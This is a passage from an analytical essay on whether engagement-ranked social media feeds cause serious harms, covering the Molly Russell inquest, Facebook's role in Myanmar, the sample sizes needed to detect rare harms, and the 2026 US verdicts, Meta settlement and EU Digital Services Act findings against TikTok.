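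A better experiment would not persuade critics who consider polarisation a political matter. Their objection is weaker for radicalisation that leads to violence, and solid evidence that recommendations contribute to it would weaken the objection further. Researchers who reserve "safety" for catastrophe would look for damage that builds up faster than a society can repair it. The closest finding in these experiments is that switching off X's algorithm did not undo its influence, but the opinions it influenced were ordinary ones that millions of voters already held.

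## Can a serious harm be recognised before it is visible?

Two of the gravest harms that people blame on feeds came to light without any trial or audit, and in both cases there was evidence of danger before anyone died. In 2017 a London schoolgirl took her own life after months of looking at posts about depression and self-harm. A coroner ruled on the posts' role in her death almost five years later. Also in 2017, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country. By then, campaigners had been warning Facebook about hate speech there for five years.

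### The death of Molly Russell

Molly Russell was 14 and seemed to be doing well at school, but she had become depressed. *Molly's Inquest*, a daily record by the Molly Rose Foundation, the charity her family founded, gives the figures that the court heard. In her last six months she saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts, of which 2,100, about a dozen a day, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Pinterest emailed her "10 depression pins you might like". Campaign Asia reported that police told the court Instagram's algorithm had recommended 476 accounts to her, 34 of them with sad or depressive content.

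The companies' computers recorded all this while she was alive, though her parents and teachers could not see it. Her father had her phone after she died, but the companies took years to give the court data about her final months, according to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*. The Telegraph found that Instagram was recommending more self-harm accounts to people who liked such accounts. In February 2019, Fortune reported that the head of Instagram had admitted the company did not find enough self-harm images before other people saw them.

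At the inquest, which ended in September 2022, a Pinterest executive conceded that the site had not been safe when Molly used it. Meta's head of health and wellbeing defended the posts on Instagram as safe and often a "cry for help", but apologised for some that broke the company's rules. In his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, the coroner, Andrew Walker, wrote that the material had probably "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way". He added that algorithms had produced "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which she had not asked for.

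An inquest establishes how someone died and does not decide who is legally liable. "More than minimal" is also a low threshold, and Walker could not know what would have happened if the feed had been different. But he had far more detail about one person's feed than any trial collects about a participant. His finding is good evidence that such material can contribute to a death, but it does not show how often this happens.

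### Five years of warnings about Myanmar

Facebook did not have to search its records to learn about the danger in Myanmar, because people kept telling the company about it. Amnesty International (2022) compiled a list of warnings from interviews, books and earlier reports. These are some of them:

| Date | Who gave the warning | What they told Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Htaike Htaike Aung, a digital rights campaigner in Myanmar | Hate speech was a problem on the platform |
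| March 2014 | Matt Schissler, an academic in Yangon | Users were spreading dehumanising language and doctored photographs |
| July 2014 | Charity workers, in a private Facebook group | Rumours were raising tension in Mandalay, where riots followed |
| March 2015 | Schissler, at the company's headquarters | Facebook could contribute to a genocide |
| May 2015 | David Madden, founder of a technology organisation in Myanmar | Facebook could play the part that radio had played in Rwanda |
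| January 2017 | Madden and other campaigners | The systems for finding and removing dangerous posts did not work |

The charity workers got no reply as the riots began. When the authorities blocked Facebook on the third day, Schissler contacted the company and got an answer immediately.

After the expulsions, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hate and that the company's response had been "slow and ineffective". The mission did not estimate how much violence the posts had caused, but called for an independent examination of that question. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on hate speech in Myanmar.

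Facebook had meanwhile paid BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess its effect on human rights in the country. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) drew on conversations with about 60 people. It describes the relationship between posts and offline harm as "not fully understood", but notes that people had linked posts to violence. When Facebook (2018) published the assessment, it agreed that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

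Amnesty International blames Facebook's ranking and recommendation algorithms for amplifying hatred of the Rohingya. Much of its evidence about the algorithms comes from leaked company documents, most of which date from after 2017 and concern Facebook in general. In one from December 2019, an employee asked what happens when a company brings viral posts to places where people already believe the worst about an ethnic group, and wrote, "The honest answer is we don't know." Amnesty's charge is consistent with an earlier finding by Facebook researchers, who said in a 2016 presentation that 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to the company's recommendation tools.

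The army was also running its own campaign. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examined 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017 to establish the military's role in spreading hate speech. The state had stigmatised the Rohingya for decades before most people in Myanmar had internet access. Because of these other influences, nobody knows how many people would have died if Facebook had ranked posts differently, and perhaps nobody ever will. But by 2015 several outsiders could see the hazard, a feed full of incitement in a country with recent communal violence.

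### Sixteen million people in each group

People who want stronger evidence than an inquest or a campaigner's warning usually ask for a randomised trial, but the trial would have to be enormous to detect a rare harm.

Suppose that 10 people in every 100,000 suffer some serious injury each year, and that a certain feed raises this to 11. Among a billion users, the feed would cause 10,000 extra cases a year. To detect the rise, researchers would give one group the feed and another group a safer version for a year. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of a false positive if the feed makes no difference, and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is

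n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two conventions, p₁ is 0.00010 and p₂ is 0.00011. The first term is 7.84, the term in square brackets is about 0.00021, and the divisor is 0.0000000001. The result is about 16.5 million people per group, or 33 million in all.

The reason is that the number of cases varies by chance. In groups of that size, researchers would expect 1,650 cases with the safer version and 1,815 with the feed, a difference of 165. Chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 59, so 165 stands out. With 20,000 people in each group, they would expect 2 cases and 2.2, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

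Larger effects are easier to find, but not by enough to help academics much:

| Yearly cases per 100,000 with the feed (10 without it) | Extra cases among a billion users | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10,000 | 16.5 million |
| 12 | 20,000 | 4.3 million |
| 15 | 50,000 | 785,000 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 235,000 |

A feed could therefore double the rate of a rare injury and still pass every trial described so far. This is a problem for the York group's claim that engineers can assess physical and psychological harm, because suicide is a physical harm and nobody could measure a feed's effect on it with an ordinary trial.

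Only the largest platforms have enough users for a trial that measures deaths, and their logs do not record who died. Such a trial would also be hard to justify. Researchers could instead measure something more common that comes before the injury, such as distress or the number of self-harm posts a person sees. They could also compare the feeds of young people who died with the feeds of similar young people who did not. Epidemiologists used this method to link smoking to lung cancer. A few hundred deaths might be enough to reveal a large difference. One weakness of the comparison is that people who are already ill look for self-harm posts. It would also require the kind of data that the Russell family waited years to get.

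### Effects that pass between people

Even a trial with 33 million participants could miss most of a harm that spreads from person to person. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) give an example with a benign effect in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*. In a national experiment, Facebook showed some American users a message that let them announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The message led directly to about 60,000 extra votes, and to another 280,000 among the users' friends. If the researchers had studied only the people who got the message, they would have missed more than four-fifths of its effect.

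The same could be true of hatred or of teenagers' misery. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* makes a similar point about trials in which one person quits the platform while her friends stay.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also doubt that short breaks can reveal harm that took years to develop. If long-time users of a language app stopped for a week, they would forget very little, and a careless researcher might conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Smokers who give up for two weeks become irritable and put on weight, so a two-week trial would make smoking look good for them. In their view, most of these problems push results towards zero, so a trial that finds no effect on individuals is weak evidence that a society is unharmed.

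However, if a positive result counts as evidence of harm and a null result counts as a flaw in the method, no trial could ever show that a feed is harmless. Bak-Coleman and colleagues concede that interactions between people can also dampen or reverse an effect. They propose randomising whole groups, such as online communities or towns, and trusting a conclusion more when methods with different weaknesses agree. Companies have long tested features on whole clusters of connected users to account for such interactions. But people in one cluster resemble and influence one another, so researchers learn less from a cluster of 1,000 than from 1,000 unconnected people, and they need even more participants to detect an effect.

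### The companies hold the evidence

Companies can usually see a harm first, because their products record what users do. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares them with asbestos makers, who noticed damage to workers' lungs early and kept quiet. Technology companies' researchers generally sign confidentiality agreements and need permission to publish, so the public tends to learn of unwelcome findings through leaks. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported from leaked documents that Facebook had studied Instagram's effect on teenagers in depth from 2019 but played down the problems in public.

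In internal research, Meta found that posts close to the subject of eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. A current project gives four academic labs data on teenage users, but the labs are not allowed to ask which posts those teenagers saw, so they cannot repeat the measurement.

Access to data has become worse in other ways. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow public posts. X told some academics to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Facebook shared a large dataset almost two years late, and researchers had published several papers before anyone discovered that it lacked nearly half of the users with known political preferences. In Myanmar, outside groups still gather their own samples. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in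 Myanmar* (2026) reports that monitoring over a year found 612 posts containing hate speech on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok. A sample like that shows that hate speech persists, but it doesn't show how many people saw the posts.

Money can influence research even if every researcher is honest. A company can give grants to scientists whose methods or questions happen to suit it, and those scientists then publish more and become editors and reviewers. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people who received its grants or fellowships, but a search for academic papers that acknowledged its funding found 472. The comparison is rough, since many grants lead to no paper and some lead to several.

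The standard of proof can also shift between studies. In one study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with up to a 10% chance of arising by luck. In the 2020 election experiments, the researchers followed good practice and corrected for having tested many outcomes. Leaving Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, a result that was significant before the correction (p = 0.015) but not after it (0.076). Both values would have met the 10% standard used in the well-being study.

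None of this proves that any particular result is wrong. Some restrictions on data followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of Facebook users' data through an academic's app. Those restrictions do protect privacy. Punishing companies for what their own researchers find also risks ending the research, because stopping it is the companies' safest response. Four current and former Meta employees alleged that company lawyers had advised researchers against collecting sensitive data about children who used its virtual reality headsets. Meta responded that any deletions were meant to protect minors' privacy.

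### Slow harms in the incident registers

Aviation authorities learn from records of near misses as well as crashes, and several organisations now keep similar records for AI. Whether a slow harm appears in these records depends partly on how the organisations define an incident.

In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal and human rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" when the harm has not happened but plausibly could.

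This wording suits slow harms quite well. Six months of self-harm posts count as a series of events, and "indirectly" allows for other causes. On the evidence from the inquest, Molly Russell's feed was a hazard during those months and became part of an incident when she died. Facebook in Myanmar in 2015 also fits the definition of a hazard. A gradual rise in partisan dislike could count as harm to communities, but it would be an incident only if somebody showed that an AI system had led to it. Until then it is at most a hazard, and "plausibly" rules out very little. Almost any feed ranked by engagement could plausibly divide people, so the whole industry might count as a permanent hazard, which would do little to help anyone decide what to investigate first.

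The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit group, records alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. An incident can be listed without proof that the system caused it. But it must be an event that editors can identify and date, and most entries start from press coverage. The database has a separate category, called "issues", for alleged harms that have not yet occurred or been detected.

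The database lists the Russell case as an incident, with a report from The New York Times, *British Ruling Pins Blame on Social Media for Teenager’s Suicide* (2022). The case had a victim, a date and a court. There is no comparable victim, date or court when a teenager's concentration fades over three years, or when people in a country slowly come to despise one another. At most, someone could file a general concern about such harms as an issue. The database also can't be used to work out how often harms occur, because fifty entries about one platform and five about another may mean only that journalists write more about the first.

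### Starting to test before the proof is in

Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, and Nathan Matias, who studies technology and society at Cornell, think the usual order of research is partly to blame for the delay. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) opens with the Russell inquest. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, the paper describes a cycle in which companies spend too little on safety research, leaving the work to outside scientists who lack data and money. Good causal evidence then comes late or never, governments hesitate without it, and companies have even less reason to pay for research.

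They first propose registries where the public can report harms, as people in some places already report polluted rivers. Officials could also add information about technology to existing records, such as those of deaths. That would help with the problem of numbers, because a national death register covers everyone. *Bad If True*, which Matias helped to develop, adds a list of possible harms in order of priority, an idea borrowed from chemical regulation. A serious report could put a harm on the list before anyone had confirmed it, and later evidence would move it up, down or off. Consumer Reports argues that personalised products particularly need this, since each user sees something different and surveys can miss harms that fall on a small group.

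The second proposal is "minimum viable evidence". Scientists often have to prove that a product causes harm before they can test a remedy. Orben and Matias would require less evidence to start those tests, so that researchers could study the harm and the remedy at the same time. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts meeting as "science courts" would decide how much evidence is enough.

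Suppose a registry holds 40 reports from families who found long runs of self-harm posts on the phones of children who had died. The reports do not establish that the posts contributed to the deaths. A panel might still decide that they justify a trial in which half of a platform's teenage users get a feed that breaks off such runs. Researchers would compare how many of the posts each group saw and how distressed each group felt. If the teenagers with the altered feed were less distressed, the trial would have tested a remedy and produced causal evidence about the harm.

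It could not show whether the change saved lives, for the same reason as before. It would also reveal remedies that backfire. After the Mandalay riots, Facebook supported "flower speech" stickers, which users in Myanmar could post in reply to hateful messages. Amnesty International reports that the stickers amplified harmful content, presumably because the ranking system counted them as engagement.

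Orben and Matias would lower the threshold further when a company obstructs independent research and is not open about its own safety tests. A company that hides its data now benefits from the uncertainty, and this rule would remove that advantage. However, obstruction is weak evidence of harm, because a company may refuse to share data for fear of lawsuits or a breach of privacy. If the remedy turns out badly, it also harms users, who had no part in the obstruction. The rule is easier to defend as a penalty for obstruction than as an inference that the system is harmful, and easier still if it leads only to a test that researchers can stop.

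The proposal helps least with polarisation. No one can report the day their country became more divided, so a registry would receive few useful entries. A panel would also have to agree that less division was the right goal before it chose a remedy to test.

### Radio thrillers, comic books and false alarms

The main argument against acting early is that people have often been wrong about new media. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the several hundred children she had studied were severely addicted to radio crime dramas and frightening films. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. The Senate held hearings, and publishers adopted a code that for decades restricted what comics could show. A historian who later examined Wertham's papers found that he had altered and exaggerated his evidence.

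Orben opened a 2020 paper, "The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics", with Preston's study. In the pattern she described, a new technology alarms the public and politicians turn to scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing, as if no one had studied earlier media. By the time they have decent evidence, the headlines are about a newer technology and the cycle starts again. She complained that research arrived too late to tell the sound worries from the baseless ones, and minimum viable evidence is partly a response to that problem.

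How much false alarms matter depends on what people do about them. Imagine 100 alarming claims about technology, of which 10 are true. A government with a low threshold for action responds to 8 of the true claims and 18 of the false ones. Each response to a true claim prevents 100 units of harm. If every response also causes 10 units of harm, the government causes 260 units to prevent 800. If every response causes 60, it causes 1,560 to prevent the same 800. A low threshold therefore makes sense for changes that do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as a trial in which some users' feeds stop recommending self-harm posts. It makes much less sense for a ban on teenagers using social media, which would cut some of them off from their friends.

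Removing posts on weaker evidence can do more harm where the government is part of the danger. BSR found that Facebook had greatly expanded freedom of expression in Myanmar, and that activists used it to organise peaceful protests. The authorities were already using vague laws to prosecute people for their posts, and a lower standard of proof for "harmful" speech would have suited them. Yet most of the local people BSR consulted were more worried about violence than about excessive removal of posts. One explained that local people were closer to the danger than the international community was.

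Defenders of early action can point out that asbestos and tobacco companies gained decades by demanding more proof. Neither these examples nor those cited against early action show how often a warning about a feed is right. Amnesty International's list looks damning partly because violence followed, and nobody has compiled the warnings about other countries where it did not. If a registry recorded warnings whether or not the predicted harm followed, a panel would have some basis for judging the next one.

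## Must someone be injured before there is a failure? American and European law

Orben and Matias want scientists to start testing remedies before anyone has proved a harm. Whether a court or regulator can act that early depends on which law applies. In the United States, someone who sues a company over its feed normally has to show that the product injured them. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a very large platform can break the law by failing to look for a danger or by doing too little about it, even if nobody can identify a victim. Both approaches faced a major test in 2026, the American one in a Los Angeles courtroom and the European one in Brussels.

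### Kaley's lawsuit

The Los Angeles plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M. or by her first name, Kaley, was 20 at the time of the trial. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), she began using YouTube at 6 and was on Instagram by 11. She sued in July 2023. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era of Social Media Platform Liability* (2026) lists the features she blamed: infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay, algorithmic recommendations and beauty filters. She said these features had made her use compulsive, which had led to anxiety, depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. She testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had.

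Her lawyers relied heavily on the companies' own documents. One Meta memo showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. The companies pointed to medical records that described abuse at home, and said her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial.

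### Seven questions for the jury

Kaley's lawyers had to prove negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person or company would take in the same circumstances. Carelessness alone does not win a case. If a supermarket leaves a puddle in an aisle all day but no one slips, there is no claim for negligence.

Michigan Public described the verdict as the first to treat social media apps as defective products. A design defect is a fault in the plan of a product, so every copy has it, like a ladder whose rungs are too thin for an adult. In much of American law, an injured person can win by proving such a defect, however careful the maker was. But the Los Angeles jurors had to judge how the companies had behaved. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) contains seven questions, which in substance are:

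1. Was Meta negligent in designing or operating Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was probably dangerous for minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that users would not realise this?
5. Did Meta fail to give an adequate warning?
6. Would a reasonable company in Meta's position have given one?
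7. Was the lack of a warning a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

The jurors answered the same questions about YouTube. The last five concern failure to warn. A company must warn customers about a danger in its product that they are unlikely to notice. The wording closely follows California's model form for ordinary goods, which appears in Justia's *CACI No. VF-1205. Products Liability*, except that "platform designer or operator" replaces "manufacturer".

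Most of the seven questions are about the company and the danger, and a jury could in principle answer them before anyone got hurt. Only questions 2 and 7 are about an injury, and Kaley needed a yes to at least one of them. Proving what system safety calls a hazard was therefore not enough. If the jurors had said no to both questions, she would have received nothing, even if they had also found that Meta designed Instagram carelessly and knew it was dangerous to children.

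In California, a substantial factor has to be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the main cause. The jurors therefore didn't have to choose between Instagram and Kaley's home life, since both could have contributed. The coroner in Molly Russell's case applied a similarly low threshold.

On 25 March 2026 the jury answered yes to every question about both companies. Good Morning America reported that each vote was ten to two, and a civil verdict in California needs only nine votes out of twelve. The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation. It also found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $3 million as punishment. Meta's share of the total was 70%.

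The jurors considered the "design or operation" of each app as a whole, so their verdict does not show which features were at fault. An engineer who wanted to make Instagram safer could not tell from their answers whether to start with the notifications, the filters or the ranking.

### The judge's rulings and the appeal

The companies had tried to stop the case before it reached a jury, relying on Section 230, which protects websites from most claims over what users post. The law firm Pearl Cohen reports that Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected this defence. She found evidence that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay had harmed Kaley independently of the posts. She also held that a company does not escape a claim merely because the harm would not have happened without users' posts, which gives a legal answer to the thought experiment about an Instagram full of drying paint.

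After the verdict, the companies asked Kuhl to set it aside or order a new trial, and she refused on 9 June. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that Meta's design features had caused Kaley's harms "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". Her ruling adds no scientific evidence on whether feeds make people ill, because a judge ruling on such a request asks whether the jurors had enough evidence for their verdict, even if she might have decided differently.

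According to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), Kuhl noted that the jury had repeatedly been told not to consider content. The verdict is therefore more useful for challenging autoplay and notifications than for challenging ranking. Kaley had also blamed algorithmic recommendations, but it is hard to say how a recommender system affected someone without looking at what it recommended.

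Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said YouTube would also appeal (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social media addiction*, 2026). Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and that no one can link it to a single app. It also argues that the lawsuit was an improper way around Section 230 and the First Amendment. If a higher court accepted that argument, it could overturn the verdict without deciding whether Instagram had harmed Kaley.

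The case was a bellwether, a trial that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026) reported more than 3,300 such suits in California's state courts and about 2,400 in federal court. Six million dollars is trivial to Meta or Google, but 5,700 awards of that size would total about $34 billion. That figure helps explain why the companies are worried, but it is not a forecast, because they would surely win some of the cases and some of the plaintiffs are school districts or governments.

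### Harms too small to prove one at a time

Lawsuits like Kaley's can miss a harm that is large in total but small as a share of all cases. In the earlier example of a rare injury, a feed raised the yearly rate from 10 people in 100,000 to 11. Among a billion users, 110,000 people a year would suffer the injury, and 10,000 of them would have avoided it with a safer feed, but nobody could tell which ones. For any one of the injured, the chance that the feed made the difference is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Civil courts decide by what is more likely than not, so on these figures alone all 110,000 people should lose. The chance reaches one half only when the feed doubles the rate.

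Real plaintiffs can present more evidence than a statistical average. Kaley had her own testimony and the companies' memos, and a jury can find that a feed worsened an existing illness without causing it. But jurors who see a young woman in distress and a set of embarrassing memos may blame the app for an illness she would have developed anyway.

### New Mexico and the law of deception

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million on a different legal theory. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued under consumer protection law in December 2023, after an undercover investigation into child sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram. He argued that Meta had misled the public about the safety of its platforms. Crowell & Moring report that the jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, which implies 75,000 violations.

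On this theory, the state has to show that the company misled people, but does not have to trace a particular child's suffering to a particular feature. The theory therefore applies to some companies that a negligence claim would miss, but it depends more on whether a company was honest about safety than on whether its product was safe. A company that openly warned customers about an addictive feed might escape liability, while one with a fairly safe feed could lose by exaggerating its safety. The New Mexico verdict is also poor evidence about the effects of a feed, because the evidence at trial concerned sexual predators far more than ranking. Jurors heard, for example, that Meta's reports of crimes against children contained so much "junk" that investigators could not use them.

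Torrez also asked a judge to find that Meta had created a public nuisance. Gettysburg Connection's *Two verdicts in two days* explains that this doctrine covers conditions that harm the general public, such as contaminated water or lead paint in houses. A judge who finds a nuisance can order the company to remove it, and Torrez wanted age verification, changes to the algorithm and an independent monitor. Public nuisance comes closest of the American theories to recognising systemic harm, because the victim is the public.

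### The $17 billion settlement

A much larger case ended in August without a verdict. A group of states had taken Meta to trial in federal court in California. According to Fortune (2026), they alleged that Meta had built features that exploited adolescents' vulnerabilities, concealed internal research linking Instagram to depression and anxiety, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. They said that this broke their consumer protection laws too. On 26 August Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

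According to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point' for reining in Big Tech* (2026), Meta will pay $12 billion over ten years. It will pay another $5 billion if YouTube, TikTok and Snap also settle, pay similar penalties and make similar changes. This unusual condition has a safety reason as well as a commercial one. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, people who left Instagram moved all the time they had spent there to other apps, so if only Meta limited teenagers' use, many might move to TikTok.

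The agreed changes include stricter time limits for teenagers, age checks and night-time blocks. Meta will also limit teenagers' "likes", as Lecher (2026) reports in *Meta to pay $17 billion*. An independent auditor will check on the company and can take concerns directly to a committee of the states. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but Tech Policy Press notes that the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The Knight-Georgetown Institute welcomes the changes in *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design, But Leaves Much on the Table*, but objects that key engagement-maximising features will stay on by default. That is a serious gap if compulsive users rarely change their settings.

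A settlement decides no legal question, so no court found that Meta had hidden its research or that infinite scroll was unreasonable, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. A company may also agree to terms that it thinks nobody could have forced on it. Asking a court to approve the changes therefore does not necessarily concede that law enforcers can regulate Meta's design, although a campaigner quoted by Tech Policy Press argued that it does. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids or a Digital Rights Risk?*, reports that some critics dislike the deal because they think the states won concessions that would have been unconstitutional as a law or court order.

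Even so, the settlement will probably affect more teenagers than the Los Angeles verdict, which awarded damages to one woman and did not change the apps. A safety engineer would call the settlement's time limits and night blocks constraints on the system, and Meta has to obey them even though nobody has established that the system failed.

### A duty to look for danger

European law starts from a different point. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 tells these companies to assess their "systemic risks" at least once a year. The Act sorts the risks into four groups:

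- the spread of illegal content;
- damage to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and privacy;
- damage to civic discourse, elections or public security;
- damage connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being.

The legal term is broader than "systemic harm" as used so far, because one user's mental illness can fall under the fourth group. A company must consider how the design of its recommender system affects each risk. Under Article 35, it must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks.

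Failing to do either is itself a breach. Similarly, a food inspector can penalise a restaurant for rats in the kitchen before any customer falls ill, and in some places for keeping no record of having checked. DSA fines can reach 6% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk Under the DSA* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. Six per cent of that would be about $11 billion.

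TikTok's risk report for 2025 shows what the duty involves. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that TikTok recognises a risk it calls "Concentrated Content", meaning runs of similar videos that break no rule but may harm a viewer's well-being through repetition. TikTok places this in a wider category of online engagement risks, which it rates as medium-high in severity and likely to occur. It concludes that its safeguards reduce the overall risk to medium.

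Isola finds little support for that conclusion. TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", software that spaces out similar videos, but the report does not say how much repetition the software allows. TikTok cites its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges as evidence that the remaining risk is only medium. But dispersion deals with videos that did not break the rules, so the number of removals cannot show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same sad theme. Isola adds that TikTok measures its tools for users by how many people adopt them, which does not show whether the tools work.

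No plaintiff would have been able to sue over this mistake, but under the DSA a regulator can.

### February and July: scrolling and strangers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. A preliminary finding is more like a charge than a verdict. The company can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission chooses whether to issue a final decision and a fine.

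The European Commission's preliminary finding of 6 February concerned TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender system (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission reasoned that constantly rewarding users with new videos feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts them into "autopilot mode", which research suggests may lead to compulsive behaviour. It also said that TikTok had ignored obvious warning signs in its assessment, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

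The Commission found that users could easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time reminders and that parents needed time and skill to set up the parental controls. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them by every available means.

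The Commission's reasoning depends on the word "may", because scientists still dispute how common compulsive use is and whether design or ranking causes it. A jury would have to decide whether TikTok had harmed a particular person, whereas the Commission has to show that the company assessed a plausible danger badly or did too little about it. This is easier to prove, and the charge suits a company that holds data on night-time use but did not examine them. Proving the charge gives less support to the demand that TikTok redesign the app, because a remedy is proportionate only if the danger is large enough to justify it.

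According to McNeil (2026), in *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*, the Commission objected on 24 July that users aged 13 to 15 could easily make their accounts public, and that anyone on the internet could see accounts belonging to 16- and 17-year-olds. A spokesperson said that this exposed children to grooming and cyberbullying. TikTok replied that it would review the findings and continue to "engage constructively". The case has little to do with recommendation, but it clearly shows a regulator treating a hazard as a breach, because the Commission could object to the accounts' visibility without counting the children whom strangers had contacted through them.

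### November: the rabbit hole

The European Commission's preliminary finding of 6 November concerned the ranking itself. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, officials objected to the feedback loop between viewing and recommendation, which they said can damage mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account. Officials told journalists that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, and that they knew of no similar enforcement action anywhere. The officials deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as videos of people showing what they eat in a day. One such video is harmless to most people, but the officials were concerned about a vulnerable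 viewer being shown hundreds or thousands of them. Focusing on permitted videos also keeps the case away from censorship, because the Commission is not asking TikTok to remove anything.

The investigators obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They concluded that TikTok's ways out of a rabbit hole do not work. Dispersion was ineffective, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The investigators are keeping some of their testing methods secret so that platforms cannot tune their feeds to pass. This is sensible, but it means that outside scientists cannot check the results, although TikTok has the right to examine the evidence. Outside checks would have been valuable because Mosnar and colleagues found that small changes of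 method could reverse the conclusion of a TikTok audit.

The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of on signals such as how long they watch. This is very close to the alignment view, because the Commission is treating watch time as a bad proxy for what users want and demanding a better one. The change would help a user who lingers over dieting videos and wishes she didn't. It might do little for a teenager who is already ill and asks for these videos, so TikTok would still need to limit how many it shows in a row, even if the user requests more.

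*Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) reports that a TikTok representative called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted the platform's architecture. As of mid-November, the company had not yet formally replied, and all three findings were still preliminary. Isola told Stokel-Walker that in earlier DSA cases the process after a preliminary finding had taken a year or more.

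The death of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American, shows why the delay matters. He took his own life in February 2022 after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Martin, an internal TikTok review found that he had been in a control group of about 10% of users. TikTok had withheld from this group design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The company had evidently recognised the hazard by then, though companies need control groups to learn whether a safeguard works, and nobody can know whether the changes would have saved him. Under American law, his family would have to prove how the lack of the safeguard affected him, while a regulator acting under the DSA could ask why so many people still lacked it.

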